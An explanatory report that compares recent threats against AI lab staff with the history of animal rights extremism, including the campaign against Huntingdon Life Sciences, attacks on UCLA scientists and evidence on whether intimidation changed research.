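# Protecting AI researchers from targeted harassment: lessons from animal research

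## Why compare AI researchers with animal researchers?

Targeted harassment means repeated threats, intimidation or intrusion aimed at a named person because of their work. From the 1970s to the 2010s, a small part of the animal rights movement, mainly in Britain and the United States, tried to stop research on animals by threatening researchers, attacking their homes and putting pressure on their suppliers. Since late 2025, people at AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have started to face threats too.

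In October 2007 someone broke a window at the home of Edythe London, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), pushed a garden hose through it and flooded the house. London studied nicotine addiction, partly in monkeys. The Animal Liberation Front claimed responsibility. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *Why I use animals in my research*, London put the damage at $20,000 to $30,000 and wrote that the attackers had publicly said they were torn between flooding the house and setting it on fire. Four months later someone tried to firebomb it, *Psychiatric News* reported in *International Outcry Follows Attacks on Neuroscientist's Home*. Nobody was home either time.

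On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay in their offices. According to WIRED, an internal message warned that a man formerly linked to Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, had expressed interest in physically harming staff. Security staff told people to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Stop AI had already expelled the man and alerted the police. By mid-April 2026 someone had attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that Stop AI and a separate group, PauseAI, then faced questions, though both groups commit themselves to nonviolence.

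In both episodes, people had to think about their safety in private life because of their work, although one was a crime against a named scientist and the other was a precaution.

### What animal research is, and why many people object to it

Animal research uses living animals to learn how bodies work, develop treatments, or check that a drug or chemical is safe. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) defines a regulated procedure under British law as one that may cause a living vertebrate or cephalopod (the group that includes octopuses) at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a competently inserted needle. British establishments carried out 2.54 million procedures in 2025, the lowest number under the 1986 Act that governs them. Nearly half consisted of breeding genetically altered animals. Of the 1.32 million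 experiments, 1% were classed as severe, 56% used mice, and most of the rest used fish, birds or rats.

Monkeys were used in 2,236 of those experiments, fewer than two in every thousand. But attackers in the United States particularly targeted people who worked with primates, according to *Examining Extremism*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

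*Millions of animals harmed in British laboratories* (2026), by Animal Aid, which opposes animal research, interprets the official figures as millions of animals harmed and, in most cases, eventually killed. The Home Office does not report deaths separately because it treats an animal's experience of dying as part of the severity rating.

The modern moral objection to animal research owes a great deal to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* came out in 1975. The history *Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research* describes his argument, which is based on interests rather than rights. Any creature that can suffer has an interest in avoiding pain, and that interest deserves the same consideration whatever the creature's species. Discounting it because of species alone is "speciesism", a word Richard Ryder coined in 1970, and Singer thinks it no easier to justify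 than racism or sexism. An experimenter would therefore have to show that the expected benefit outweighs the harm, with the animal's interests counted in full. This is hard to show before the experiment, when nobody knows how many people the result will help.

Opponents also make scientific arguments. Kathy Guillermo of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a large American campaign group, told Psychiatric News that findings in animals carry over poorly to humans, that some studies are redundant, and that some university committees had failed to monitor their laboratories. The campaign group NAVS, in *Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing*, points to newer methods such as organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs) and computer models.

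Defenders answer both points. Edythe London argued that human addicts enter studies after years of drug use, which animal studies can rule out, and that a treatment needs testing before anyone knows it is safe to try on people. Darrel Regier of the American Psychiatric Association told Psychiatric News that cell cultures and computer models cannot reproduce how a whole body works. Researchers say the experiments critics call redundant are replication. Many scientists also accept the "3Rs", which William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959: replace animals where possible, reduce their number and refine procedures to lessen suffering. Alan Goldberg, who directed a centre for alternatives to animal testing at Johns Hopkins University, conceded that ten years earlier most scientists had never heard of the 3Rs.

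People disagree partly about facts (how often animal research produces benefits, and whether another method could produce them) and partly about how much an animal's suffering matters. Better evidence could narrow the factual disagreement, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the animal's claim comes first.

Many people who have never threatened anyone also object to medical testing on animals. Most Britons called it morally wrong in 2003, when Gallup put the same question in Britain and the United States. Almost two-thirds of Americans polled by Gallup accepted it in 2001, but Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* found them almost evenly split in May 2026, with a record low of 45% accepting it (Washington Times, 2026) and 48% calling it wrong (NAVS). CSIS counted only two American attacks or plots between 2015 and January 2021. Violence faded in the United States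 while disapproval grew, so a loss of sympathy for animals cannot explain the decline in violence.

### The groups and their history

Animal rights extremism means crime, or threats of crime, used to stop the use of animals. Understanding Animal Research, a British organisation that exists to defend animal research, stresses in *Animal Rights Extremism* that most animal rights activism is legal and peaceful. Its view carries some weight because it has little reason to play down extremism.

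The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) is a label that any activist can adopt. Its guidelines require "all necessary precautions" against harming any animal, human or nonhuman, but people using the name claimed responsibility for trying to firebomb a UCLA researcher's home in 2006.

The Animal Rights Militia had no such rule. In 1983, NZPA-Reuter's *Bombs go to U.K. targets* reported five letter bombs in one day that police believed the group had sent.

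Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) was a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS), then the world's largest animal-testing contractor. It relied heavily on secondary targeting, meaning pressure on the suppliers, banks, insurers, investors or customers of the organisation a campaign wants to close. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) traces the campaign's course through documents, trial observation and twenty interviews with activists who had helped to organise it. Understanding Animal Research's *The early history of animal rights extremism* gives the fullest chronology of the earlier decades.

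| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | The Band of Mercy, a breakaway from Britain's hunt saboteurs, sets fire to a Hoechst drug laboratory, the first arson by British animal rights activists | Understanding Animal Research |
| 1976 | Ronnie Lee, who had gone to prison for his part in the Band of Mercy, founds the ALF | Understanding Animal Research |
| 1979 | An American branch of the ALF raids New York University's medical center | CSIS |
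| 1982 | A package from the Animal Rights Militia injures an official at Margaret Thatcher's offices | NZPA-Reuter |
| 1985 | Attackers throw two petrol bombs at the home of the Nobel laureate John Vane | Understanding Animal Research |
| 1989–90 | Bombers use high explosive at Bristol University and against two veterinary researchers | Understanding Animal Research |
| 1999 | Activists who had just forced a cat-breeding farm to close launch SHAC | Ellefsen and Busher |
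| 2001 | An assailant hits HLS's chief executive, Brian Cass, over the head with a pickaxe handle | Ellefsen and Busher |
| 2007 | Some 700 police officers raid 32 addresses in three countries and arrest SHAC's British founders | Ellefsen and Busher |
| 2014 | SHAC announces its end | Ellefsen and Busher |

Nobody died in the 82 American attacks and plots that CSIS counted between 1994 and January 2021, and Ellefsen and Busher found that SHAC's activists never used lethal force. They attribute much of this restraint to limits that activists set for themselves. Luck must have helped too, because 87% of the American incidents involved explosives or incendiaries.

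### Protest, civil disobedience, harassment and violence

Lawful protest includes marches, letters, leaflets and pickets. Ellefsen and Busher report about 850 lawful demonstrations outside HLS's two main British sites between 2000 and 2002. A recent AI example is the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in July 2026 (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). PauseAI's American branch has volunteers sign a nonviolence pledge, turns away signs that could suggest violence and assigns someone to keep the pavement clear.

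Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and without violence to make a point, and it usually leads to arrest. In February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of an OpenAI office. GeekWire reported that 13 students were arrested in 2026 after occupying the company's lobbying office in Washington. PauseAI does not permit this kind of action and says Stop AI's founders set up their own group for that reason.

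Harassment targets individuals. Around 2001, neighbours of people linked to HLS received hundreds of letters spreading malicious rumours, including false claims that those people were paedophiles. The British drug industry counted 135 "home visits" that year, its term for protests or attacks at the homes of people linked to animal research.

Violence covers assault, arson and bombing. In August 2008 a firebomb struck the home of a biomedical researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the family escaped with two young children down a ladder from an upstairs window. UC Santa Cruz's *Community shows overwhelming support for UCSC research scientists* (2008) records that leaflets left in a coffee house days earlier had listed the family's address. Publishing private details like this so that others can reach someone is called doxxing. The Humane Society of the United States, an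 animal welfare organisation, contributed $2,500 to the reward for catching the attackers.

These distinctions apply to acts, and groups do not always fit on one side. British police counted around 1,200 incidents connected with animal research in 2006, and only a quarter of them were crimes, but some people tried over SHAC had taken part in both its open and its secret work. The boundaries are also in dispute. Some activists call the American prosecutions of the 2000s a "Green Scare" and object that the attacks had killed and injured no one. Speaking of Research, a group of scientists who defend animal studies, accuses PETA of tacitly approving of the ALF because PETA's founder refused to condemn it. PETA describes itself as peaceful and legal. Refusing to condemn a group is still speech, and a law against it would apply to many people who have done nothing unlawful. The Lowy Institute,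 an Australian think tank, argues similarly that groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI express real public concern about AI, and that confusing them with violent extremists would damage both policy and democratic debate.

### Safety researchers, and what fear can change

Safety researchers, who work inside and outside AI companies, study how to make AI systems reliable, controllable and safe. Many of them share the protesters' worries. Huo spoke to researchers who think the leading companies are racing to build more autonomous systems while safety work falls behind. Someone waiting outside an office cannot tell these people from their colleagues, and the advice about badges that Friday in San Francisco went to everyone. If intimidation drives people out of AI companies, it may drive out those who most agree with the critics.

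There is some reason to expect hostility towards AI researchers as a group. *The role of worldviews, radicalization risk factors, and personality* (2025) found that approval of harassing scientists was more strongly linked to feeling threatened than to feeling unfairly deprived. The paper mentions AI among the kinds of research that people may find threatening. Approving of harassment is very different from taking part in it, though.

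Animal research offers evidence on whether intimidation changes who enters a field and who stays, whether it leads scientists to stop putting their names to their work or talking about it in public, and whether it causes them to drop topics that attract attackers. In August 2006 Dario Ringach, a UCLA neuroscientist who worked on vision, sent the ALF an e-mail headed "You win" and promised to stop experimenting on animals. *Researcher vows to stop using animals* (Erlandson, 2006) reported that activists had been harassing him and visiting his neighbours for a couple of years, and that he asked them to leave his family alone.

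Ringach was a target, but people who were never attacked have also given up lawful speech or research out of fear. This is called the chilling effect, and it is harder to see. Speaking of Research holds that extremists attack relatively few scientists and frighten many more into silence. But Goldberg and John Gluck, a former primate researcher who turned to bioethics, both told Psychiatric News that attacks like those at UCLA made scientists dig in their heels.

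### What makes the animal case informative

The conflict over animal research lasted about four decades, from the arson of 1973 to the end of SHAC, which is long enough to see how tactics changed as the authorities responded. Threats against AI researchers go back about a year.

British police and the drug industry also kept figures on incidents, and CSIS did the same for the United States. These counts are incomplete. The American series leaves out vandalism and other crimes that did not meet its definition of terrorism. Counts of attacks also don't include students who quietly picked another subject, so evidence on careers has to come from surveys and scientists' own accounts.

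Finally, Britain and the United States faced many of the same tactics, and in SHAC's case the same campaign, but responded with different laws. In 2005 the British Parliament made it a specific offence to interfere with contracts in order to harm an animal research organisation, or to intimidate people connected with one, and the government set up a national police unit to deal with extremism. In 2006 the US Congress passed a federal law protecting "animal enterprises", including farms, zoos and circuses as well as laboratories, and the FBI pursued the underground cells. Because each country changed its policing at about the same time as its law, it is difficult to credit the decline to either change alone.

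## How did campaigns against animal research put pressure on people?

The campaign against HLS started from a real scandal. In March 1997 Channel 4 broadcast *It's a Dog's Life*, a documentary with secretly filmed footage of staff hitting beagles in the company's laboratories. HLS sacked the employees, who then faced prosecution. Oborne (2001), in a *Spectator* article that otherwise defended HLS warmly, conceded that the company had first tried to cover up the affair. The senior managers left and a new team took over. According to *Assessing the challenge of policing animal rights extremism in the UK* (Mills, 2012), a police officer's doctoral thesis, HLS lost its licence for six months and its shares fell from £1.13 to 2.5p in three years. PETA also pursued HLS but withdrew when the company threatened to sue.

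HLS was already in trouble when SHAC chose it as a target. Greg Avery, a SHAC founder, later said the company was "already in a financial mess". GlaxoWellcome, a large drug company, had stopped dealing with HLS in 1998, according to The Pharma Letter's *GSK targeted by animal rights extremists* (2006). This makes it hard to say how much of the company's decline came from intimidation and how much from its own conduct.

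Avery and a second founder, Heather Nicholson, had learned their method by campaigning against much smaller businesses. Between 1990 and 1999, campaigns closed two rabbit breeders, a beagle kennels, a cat farm and an Oxford University farm. A former ALF prisoner told Ellefsen and Busher that activists had gone "all over the place" before then, and that concentrating on one site until it closed was a new idea.

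Consort, a family-run beagle kennels, closed after a ten-month campaign. Protesters demonstrated lawfully by day, while other people damaged property, started fires and assaulted people at night. Hillgrove, which bred cats in Oxfordshire, stayed open for about two years under pressure. A letter bomb injured its owner, who offered in January 1999 to sell the cats to the campaign for £200,000. The activists refused to pay what they called "blood money", and the farm closed later that year. Mills thinks the government tolerated these campaigns as a form of protest because it had not realised that drug companies depended on such suppliers.

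### An open organisation and hidden cells

In November 1999 Avery, Nicholson and Natasha Avery set up SHAC with about ten other activists and gave themselves three years to close HLS. HLS was by far the largest target the movement had taken on.

The campaign's open organisation, SHAC UK, researched HLS, chose most of the targets and sent the details to supporters. In 2009 it claimed to have a mailing list of 10,000. Hidden cells, many of which used the ALF's name, damaged property and made threats. People who set fire to cars therefore used the same information as people who wrote letters or held placards.

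How closely SHAC's public campaign coordinated with the people who committed violence is hard to establish. Its website encouraged only lawful action, such as polite letters and demonstrations at company premises, and SHAC always denied any part in violence. A judge in the later trials called the defendants' appeal to the right to protest "a sham". Mills suspected that the leaders kept directing the campaign from prison, but inferred this mainly from changes in the pattern of incidents.

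SHAC UK and the cells needed each other. Without SHAC UK's direction, the cells could not realistically have closed a company that size. A letter announcing a picket is also much more alarming to someone who knows that other people on the list have had their cars burned. Researchers call a militant wing's influence on its moderate allies the "radical flank effect". Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'* uses SHAC as its example.

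Most of the activity was lawful. The figure of 850 demonstrations outside HLS's sites comes from one HLS security manager, who told Mills that attendance ranged from two people to more than a thousand. Police counted about 1,200 incidents in 2006, most of them related to SHAC, but they included polite emails, so the total is a poor guide to how dangerous the campaign was. Officers also missed some crimes, because they did not always ask where the owner of a vandalised car worked.

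### From the laboratory to its bank

Greg Avery, a co-founder of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), decided that shouting at staff at Huntingdon Life Sciences' rural laboratories achieved little. The company's shareholders were easier to influence. In March 2000 SHAC wrote to 1,700 private investors threatening pickets, and hundreds sold their shares immediately, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001). One pensioner who kept the shares found protesters outside the house holding pictures of beagle puppies.

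In 2000, SHAC also published the names of larger investors, including the Labour Party's pension fund. Labour ordered its shares sold, activists demonstrated outside the homes of fund management firms' directors, and two weeks later 32 million HLS shares were put up for sale at a penny each. Phillips & Drew, a fund manager that held some of Labour's shares, sold after bomb threats. *The siege of Huntingdon* (2000), published in The Independent that June, reported that activists had discovered how to hurt the company financially.

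Losing its lender was more dangerous for HLS. NatWest, its bank for many years, had stood by it through demonstrations at branches, damage to cash machines and threats to directors. Then the Royal Bank of Scotland took over NatWest. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity that banked with the new owner, asked it to consider withdrawing the loan, and the deputy chairman replied that the bank shared the public's concern. The RSPCA's request was lawful. The bank's answer may have been sincere, but Oborne doubted it because the bank also served Inveresk, another company that tested on animals.

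Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS) had a loan of about £22 million that expired in August 2000, and in January 2001 the bank refused to renew it. IR Impact reported that HLS was within a couple of days of bankruptcy when an anonymous investor, later revealed to be the American investment firm Stephens, offered credit. The press may have made the escape look narrower than it was. The Pharma Letter's *Huntingdon fighting to survive* (2001) reported that HLS was already arranging new finance with two American groups and that HLS denied its bank had cut it off early. *huntingdons 11th hour reprieve* (2001), by the campaigning charity Animal Aid, called the press coverage "hysterically pro-Huntingdon" and said the new loan did little more than delay the company's collapse.

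Activists then increased the pressure on the firms that held and traded HLS's shares. HSBC and Barclays stopped holding shares for HLS investors after receiving threatening letters. Winterflood Securities was one of HLS's last two market-makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell a company's shares. It pulled out that spring after protesters gathered outside employees' homes, and said it was "fed-up with the whole thing", according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Bowing to pressure 'fuels intimidation'* (2001). The other market-maker left too, and from the start of May nobody could trade HLS shares on the London Stock Exchange.

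By July no commercial bank in Britain would give HLS an account. Ellefsen and Busher repeat press reports that HLS was hours from bankruptcy. The Department of Trade and Industry let HLS use one of the department's own accounts at the Bank of England. According to The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company*, this allowed HLS to process more than £100 million in receipts and payments a year.

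"Bail out" overstates the help the government gave Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS). The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Parliament that HLS would receive no overdraft or other financial support and would repay the direct costs of the banking service (Hansard, 2001). She called the intimidation of a company's financial providers unique and said the government did not mean to become a "supplier of last resort" for firms in temporary difficulty. In a later answer, also in Hansard, she explained that the department had agreed to provide basic banking, if necessary, when HLS was refinanced, so ministers had evidently foreseen the problem.

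Ellefsen and Busher date the broad turn to secondary targeting to 2001, when SHAC UK expanded its targets from HLS and its shareholders to customers and service providers, and then to those firms' suppliers. Over the whole campaign, more than 250 companies cut ties with HLS. Some later returned, including GlaxoWellcome's successor, and SHAC never again came close to closing HLS.

HLS made its owners harder to find by moving its parent company to the United States, where shareholders could stay anonymous. According to Pincock's *Animal extremists get company delisted?*, HLS's chief executive was waiting at the New York Stock Exchange in September 2005 when the exchange called off the listing, moments before trading in the parent's shares was due to begin. Activists had been protesting at the homes of the exchange's directors and senior officials, and had vandalised directors' boats at a yacht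 club. The shares went onto a separate electronic market the next year, and the company went private in 2009.

### Why a bank gives in before a laboratory

HLS could only have satisfied the campaign by closing, but a bank or cleaning firm that worked with it could end its own trouble by dropping one contract, often a small one. Few of these contracts were profitable enough to justify hiring guards, frightening staff and drawing protests to people's homes. An HLS spokesman admitted that London's financial firms had little commercial reason to stay once the threats became personal.

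In *Changing City standards*, a letter replying to Oborne, Yassukovich (2001) argued that fear was only part of the explanation, because City firms no longer felt loyal to the companies they served. The firms treated these companies as counterparties in a deal and dropped them as quickly as possible when the risk changed. That would explain why large, well-guarded banks left as well as small brokers. But fear clearly mattered too. A director of one of the last two market-makers refused to speak to Oborne on the record for fear of what might happen to colleagues' families. People who take jobs in animal laboratories probably expect some hostility, but traders at a brokerage do not.

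Every firm that left increased the pressure on those that stayed, since the campaign had fewer targets. All of them might have been safer if none had left, but no firm could count on the others to stay. The drug industry's trade body warned in 2001 that giving way would encourage more intimidation, but The Independent found that the City of London had no common strategy and that companies often gave in at the first sign of trouble. Activists used the same approach against the builder of a new Oxford University laboratory. A letter warned its investors that they could expect protests, and the company's shares fell by 20%.

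Medical charities tried to put lawful secondary pressure on banks in support of animal research. Kenyon (2001), in *Financial houses scared off by vivisectionist threats*, reported that the Association of Medical Research Charities was looking for another bank and might advise its members to do the same, and that the Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research, was expected to leave HSBC.

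Small suppliers were also vulnerable because they could not afford injunctions, which are civil court orders that forbid named acts, or forbid people from coming near a person or place, with penalties for breach. HLS obtained one in 2003, and seven Japanese drug companies did so in 2004. Mills compared criminal damage at employees' homes in February and September 2004. All 19 attacks in February hit people from three Japanese companies, while the 13 in September were spread across seven unrelated companies of very different types. Mills attributes the change to the injunctions, and it looks like target substitution, in which attackers move to easier targets when their first ones become better protected. Two months of data are weak evidence for that conclusion, but Avery explained the reasoning in a newspaper interview ("Even an elephant can be brought down by a fly"), and SHAC said that 100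 suppliers had dropped HLS during 2004.

Most suppliers had not prepared for these campaigns. For *The animal rights movement*, Green (2014) interviewed 20 people from universities, testing companies, equipment makers and security firms. The testing companies and equipment makers received most of the attacks and mainly reacted afterwards. Businesses did not usually consider the threat when they chose suppliers or clients, and published guidance on business security gave them no specific help with it.

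Two American firms held out longest. Stephens kept its loan in place, and the Bank of New York kept administering HLS's American shares after someone drilled holes in a senior executive's boat and set it adrift. An HLS spokesman said that the two most resilient institutions were not British. Their senior directors lived across the Atlantic, further from most of the activists. But Mills says Stephens eventually withdrew under pressure.

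Secondary targeting can also be lawful. Mills counted 287 incidents against 41 financial companies between 2006 and 2009, most of them demonstrations. In early 2006 activists toured a group of City firms every other Friday and committed no crimes during those protests. Some targets had only a remote link to HLS. Protesters went to a London futures exchange because it belonged to the same group as the American market that traded shares in HLS's parent. A pension fund that sells its shares after reading a leaflet may have been persuaded by the argument, but Phillips & Drew sold after bomb threats, so its sale isn't evidence of what its managers thought of animal testing.

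### Newchurch

Darley Oaks Farm, near Newchurch in Staffordshire, bred guinea pigs for laboratories. Activists harassed its owners and the owners' friends, employees and suppliers for six years. Pharmafile's *Animal rights and wrongs* describes how the pressure spread to the local golf club, tennis club and pub. An injunction controlled protests at the farm, but the family struggled to buy fuel for its machinery and had to destroy its dairy herd because nobody would collect the milk.

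In 2004 an underground group outside the SHAC campaign dug up the remains of a guinea pig farm owner's mother-in-law and said it would keep them until the farm stopped breeding the animals. The farm gave up in August 2005. Ellefsen and Busher call the tactic a success "in a sense", but six years of losing suppliers must have contributed too, so we can't tell how much difference the grave robbery made.

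The theft more clearly harmed the movement. The public was disgusted and blamed SHAC and other campaigners as well as the thieves. A former ALF prisoner described the theft to Ellefsen and Busher as a "master stroke" in the short term but a public relations disaster in the long term. Another activist thought it marked the day "when the big change came". Ellefsen and Busher write that nobody repeated the tactic, but that seems to be true only of Britain. Mills records that in 2009 extremists desecrated the grave of the mother of the chief executive of Novartis, a Swiss drug company and HLS customer.

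### Why violence against people stayed rare

SHAC's supporters frightened many people but physically injured very few. Ellefsen and Busher argue that policing cannot fully explain this pattern, because activists were holding back before the police response became severe.

At first, the activists thought they were winning. Their early protests, which included camps with banners at directors' homes, were intimidating but milder than the bombs and contamination scares of the previous two decades. A former activist remembered about ten people turning up at a London company's champagne reception, where one of them kicked over a table. The next day the *Financial Times* quoted terrified witnesses, and the company cut ties with HLS. Activists who could get results like that saw little need for harsher tactics. However, Mills describes firebombed cars and letters containing razor blades in the same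 period.

Two exceptions came in 2001, when Brian Cass was assaulted and someone sprayed ammonia in the face of HLS's marketing director in front of his wife and children. SHAC UK's spokeswoman condemned the assaults. Some prominent activists, including the ALF's founder, Ronnie Lee, either did not condemn them or seemed to approve. Later assaults nearly always happened when somebody tried to stop activists damaging property.

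Ellefsen and Busher attribute the limits on violence partly to strategy and partly to moral principle. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty wanted to ruin Huntingdon Life Sciences financially, and threats and property damage were already driving the company's partners away. Serious violence would have brought more arrests and reduced public sympathy for the open side of the campaign, which the campaign could not work without. Activists on both the open and clandestine sides also professed the principle of nonviolence in the Animal Liberation Front's guidelines, and much of the movement criticized those who excused violence. But some cells defined violence as injury to a living body, so they could regard threats and even arson as nonviolent.

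Most of Ellefsen and Busher's interviewees came from the open side of the campaign and knew less about how the cells made decisions. The interviewers did not ask directly about restraint, and people who went to prison for a cause have reason to describe it as principled. But Mills, who saw the campaign from the police side, agrees that extremists had many opportunities to assault people and very rarely took them.

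The police response sometimes made activists more militant. A court jailed SHAC's three founders for six months in November 2001, and a former activist recalled people reasoning that if shouting outside a laboratory led to arrest, they might as well do something more militant. After the 2007 raids, cells in mainland Europe attacked SHAC targets with explosive and incendiary devices, and one group said it was prepared to do physical harm. In Britain, some of those who remained wanted to go underground, but most did not. They were tired and afraid of prison, and many had concluded that they needed public support. Activists moved towards promoting veganism and campaigning against livestock farming.

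Ellefsen and Busher call SHAC's early years a de-escalation, but with reservations. Letter bombs became rarer while damage at private homes became more common, and the accumulation of smaller incidents seems to have affected the people targeted more than the bombs had.

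## Did intimidation change who did animal research and what they studied?

As far as anyone has measured, most animal researchers continued their work. The best data come from a *Nature* poll in January 2011, almost four years after British police raided SHAC. Fewer than 4% of the animal researchers who responded had changed their work because of activists. But the poll surveyed working biologists, so it excluded people who had already left. The attackers also concentrated on a small number of scientists, at least one of whom gave in.

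### What scientists told Nature

*Nature* e-mailed roughly 20,000 biologists, promising anonymity and offering a prize draw for £100 of shopping vouchers. *Animal research* (Cressey, 2011) reports 980 replies, 689 from people who experimented on animals and 291 from people who did not. *Nature* asked whether they "or anyone you know" had been negatively affected by animal rights activists. It then asked animal researchers who said yes whether they had changed the direction or practice of their research as a result.

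| Where they worked | Experimented on animals | They or someone they knew had been affected | Changed their research as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 179 | 54 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 12 | 1 |
| Rest of Europe | 216 | 57 | 9 |
| Rest of the world | 258 | 46 | 8 |
| All | 689 | 169 (24.5%) | 26 (3.8%) |

About a quarter of the animal researchers in the poll had been affected by activists or knew someone who had, and 15% of that quarter (26 people) changed something about their work. Only one of the 26 was British, although SHAC had been based in Britain. The poll included just 36 British animal researchers, so this means very little. Of the 291 respondents who did not work with animals, 59 had been affected or knew someone who had, and five of those 59 said activists had influenced their choice of research.

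Scientists' own doubts changed more research than activists did. Of the 689 animal researchers, 107 had at some point had misgivings about the role of animals in their work, and 54 of them had changed what they were doing, about twice as many as the 26 who changed because of activists. Among scientists who did not work with animals, ethical concerns had influenced the choices of 84, and activists had influenced five. The comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently. *Nature* also didn't ask where the doubts came from. Some may have started with a leaflet or a lecture, in which case peaceful persuasion probably moved more scientists than threats did. PETA's *Former Animal Experimenter Says 'Responsible' Research Is Not Enough* describes how John Gluck, a primate researcher who turned to bioethics, changed his mind by thinking about the monkeys after decades in animal laboratories.

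Far more scientists thought activists threatened research than had changed their own work because of them. Of all respondents, 58% agreed that activists posed a real threat to essential biomedical research, as did 52 of the 66 in Britain. They may have been repeating a common fear in the profession, and they may also have known of losses that would not show up in a poll of people still in the field.

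### Who was missing from the poll

The e-mail was unlikely to reach someone who had left biology by 2011, and would not have reached a student who had considered working with monkeys but chose computer science instead. Only 76 of the 980 respondents were graduate students, so the poll provides little evidence about people at the start of their careers.

The order of the questions also hid some of the chilling effect. *Nature* asked about changes to research only if people had first said that they or someone they knew had been affected. A biologist who dropped a plan to use monkeys after reading about a firebomb in the newspaper could honestly have answered no, and would then not have been asked whether their research had changed.

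Primate researchers, the group most at risk, also had little effect on the average. Of the 689 animal researchers, more than 80% worked with mice or rats and only 38 worked with primates, one of them in Britain. Even if a third of the primate researchers had given up a project out of fear, the overall figure would still have been under 6%.

The 980 replies amount to about 5% of the biologists *Nature* e-mailed. The true response rate may have been even lower, because *Nature* sent a second invitation with its Nature Alerts e-mail. People with a bad experience may have been keener to reply, which would make the effect look too large. Frightened people may have deleted the e-mail even if replies were anonymous, which would make it look too small.

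The poll's wording inflates the numbers in two ways. Dozens of people can know somebody affected by the same notorious attack, so 169 is not a count of victims. And a change in the "practice" of research could be as small as moving an experiment to a room with a better lock. Probably fewer than 26 people in the poll gave up a topic, though the total including people outside the poll is probably far higher.

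### The UCLA scientists

Dario Ringach is the clearest case of intimidation driving a scientist out of a line of research. *Winners and Losers in the Animal Research Wars* (*American Scientist*, 2008), by two scientists who had also been targets, describes him as a tenured professor with a successful, funded programme. UCLA said it had no plans to stop animal experiments. Ringach had put up with insulting phone calls and demonstrations outside his house, but he quit after strangers began approaching and frightening his children.

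In June 2006 the ALF claimed responsibility for a firebomb meant for Ringach's colleague Lynn Fairbanks, who directed a UCLA centre that studied primate behaviour. The attackers got the address wrong and nearly burned the porch of a 70-year-old neighbour. Ringach sent the "You win" e-mail about two months later. UPI (2006) reported that he used it to ask for his name to be removed from the websites that attacked his work.

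The ALF's press office pointed out that Ringach's e-mail gave no explicit reason for quitting, but his colleagues did not doubt that he had quit out of fear. Edythe London wrote in the Los Angeles Times that a UCLA scientist had given up studying how the brain receives information from the retina because he feared violence against his family. UCLA neurobiologists complained in the Daily Bruin (2006) that the university's response, a press release and some security, was inadequate. Better protection might have kept Ringach in the work, but nobody can know that.

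Ringach stayed at the university and eventually spoke publicly again. In 2013 he defended animal research at a forum in Wisconsin. According to The Daily Cardinal's *Speaker discusses moral dilemma of animal research testing at UW forum* (2013), he asked the audience whether they would save a mouse or a child from a burning house. He argued that someone who strictly believed in animal rights would have to toss a coin, and that hardly anyone would. He also rejected the charge that scientists oppose alternatives to animals, saying, "We are the ones who develop them."

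London kept working on addiction after the flood of 2007 and the firebomb of 2008. She had strong reasons to, having spent three decades on the subject and lost her father to complications of nicotine dependence. David Jentsch, another UCLA neuroscientist, also carried on after someone set fire to his car in 2009.

Scientists who stay in animal research, unlike Ringach, can still lose a good deal to intimidation. An Associated Press report that the Sun Journal printed in 2008 describes Audie Leventhal, a University of Utah neuroscientist who studied ageing in the brains of monkeys. Attackers poured glass-eating acid over one of his homes and salted the lawn of another. Leventhal swore never to give up the research, and he hasn't been counted among those who did. But his wife bought a gun, and he had mostly been living out of state since the protests began. He continued the monkey experiments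 but refused to teach, because a class would give activists a fixed time and place to find him.

Public statements by scientists who stayed probably understate the damage. The Associated Press found many of them reluctant to discuss it, because any sign that attacks were working might bring more. Leventhal said that even after retiring he would tell the activists he hadn't. They had some reason to worry, since extremist websites were still boasting about Ringach more than a year after the e-mail. According to American Scientist, most targets persevere, but the magazine gives no figures.

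### The Cambridge primate centre

In 1998 Cambridge University applied for money to build what would have been Europe's largest primate laboratory, with about 100 animals, for research on conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and stroke. It dropped the plan in January 2004. Scientists and campaigners both described this as a victory for the protesters, but the university denied that it was.

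Planning held the project up for years. South Cambridgeshire District Council turned it down twice. The Independent's *Cambridge research centre bid thwarted by protest fears* reports that the committee accepted that the centre was in the national interest and broke no other planning rule. It refused permission because the police expected protests there and no conditions on the building could make the site safe. A public inquiry sat for 11 days between November 2002 and January 2003, and its inspector also recommended refusal. John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, overruled the inspector in November 2003 on the grounds of "national need", BBC News reported.

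By then the project was short of money. Cambridge University Reporter's *Primate research facility at 307 Huntingdon Road* (2003), an official notice published a few weeks before Prescott's decision, attributed the shortfall in both building and running costs to inflation, new regulations and the university's worsening finances. Arthur (2004), in *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre*, reported that costs had risen from £24 million to £32 million, at a time when the university expected to overspend by £19 million over two years. Part of the increase was for security, but no published figures show how much.

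The university tried and failed to get other organisations to share the financial risk. It wrote in its final notice, in the Cambridge University Reporter of 28 January 2004, that the risk was "largely due to extended delays in the planning process" and that protesters had caused the delays "in part".

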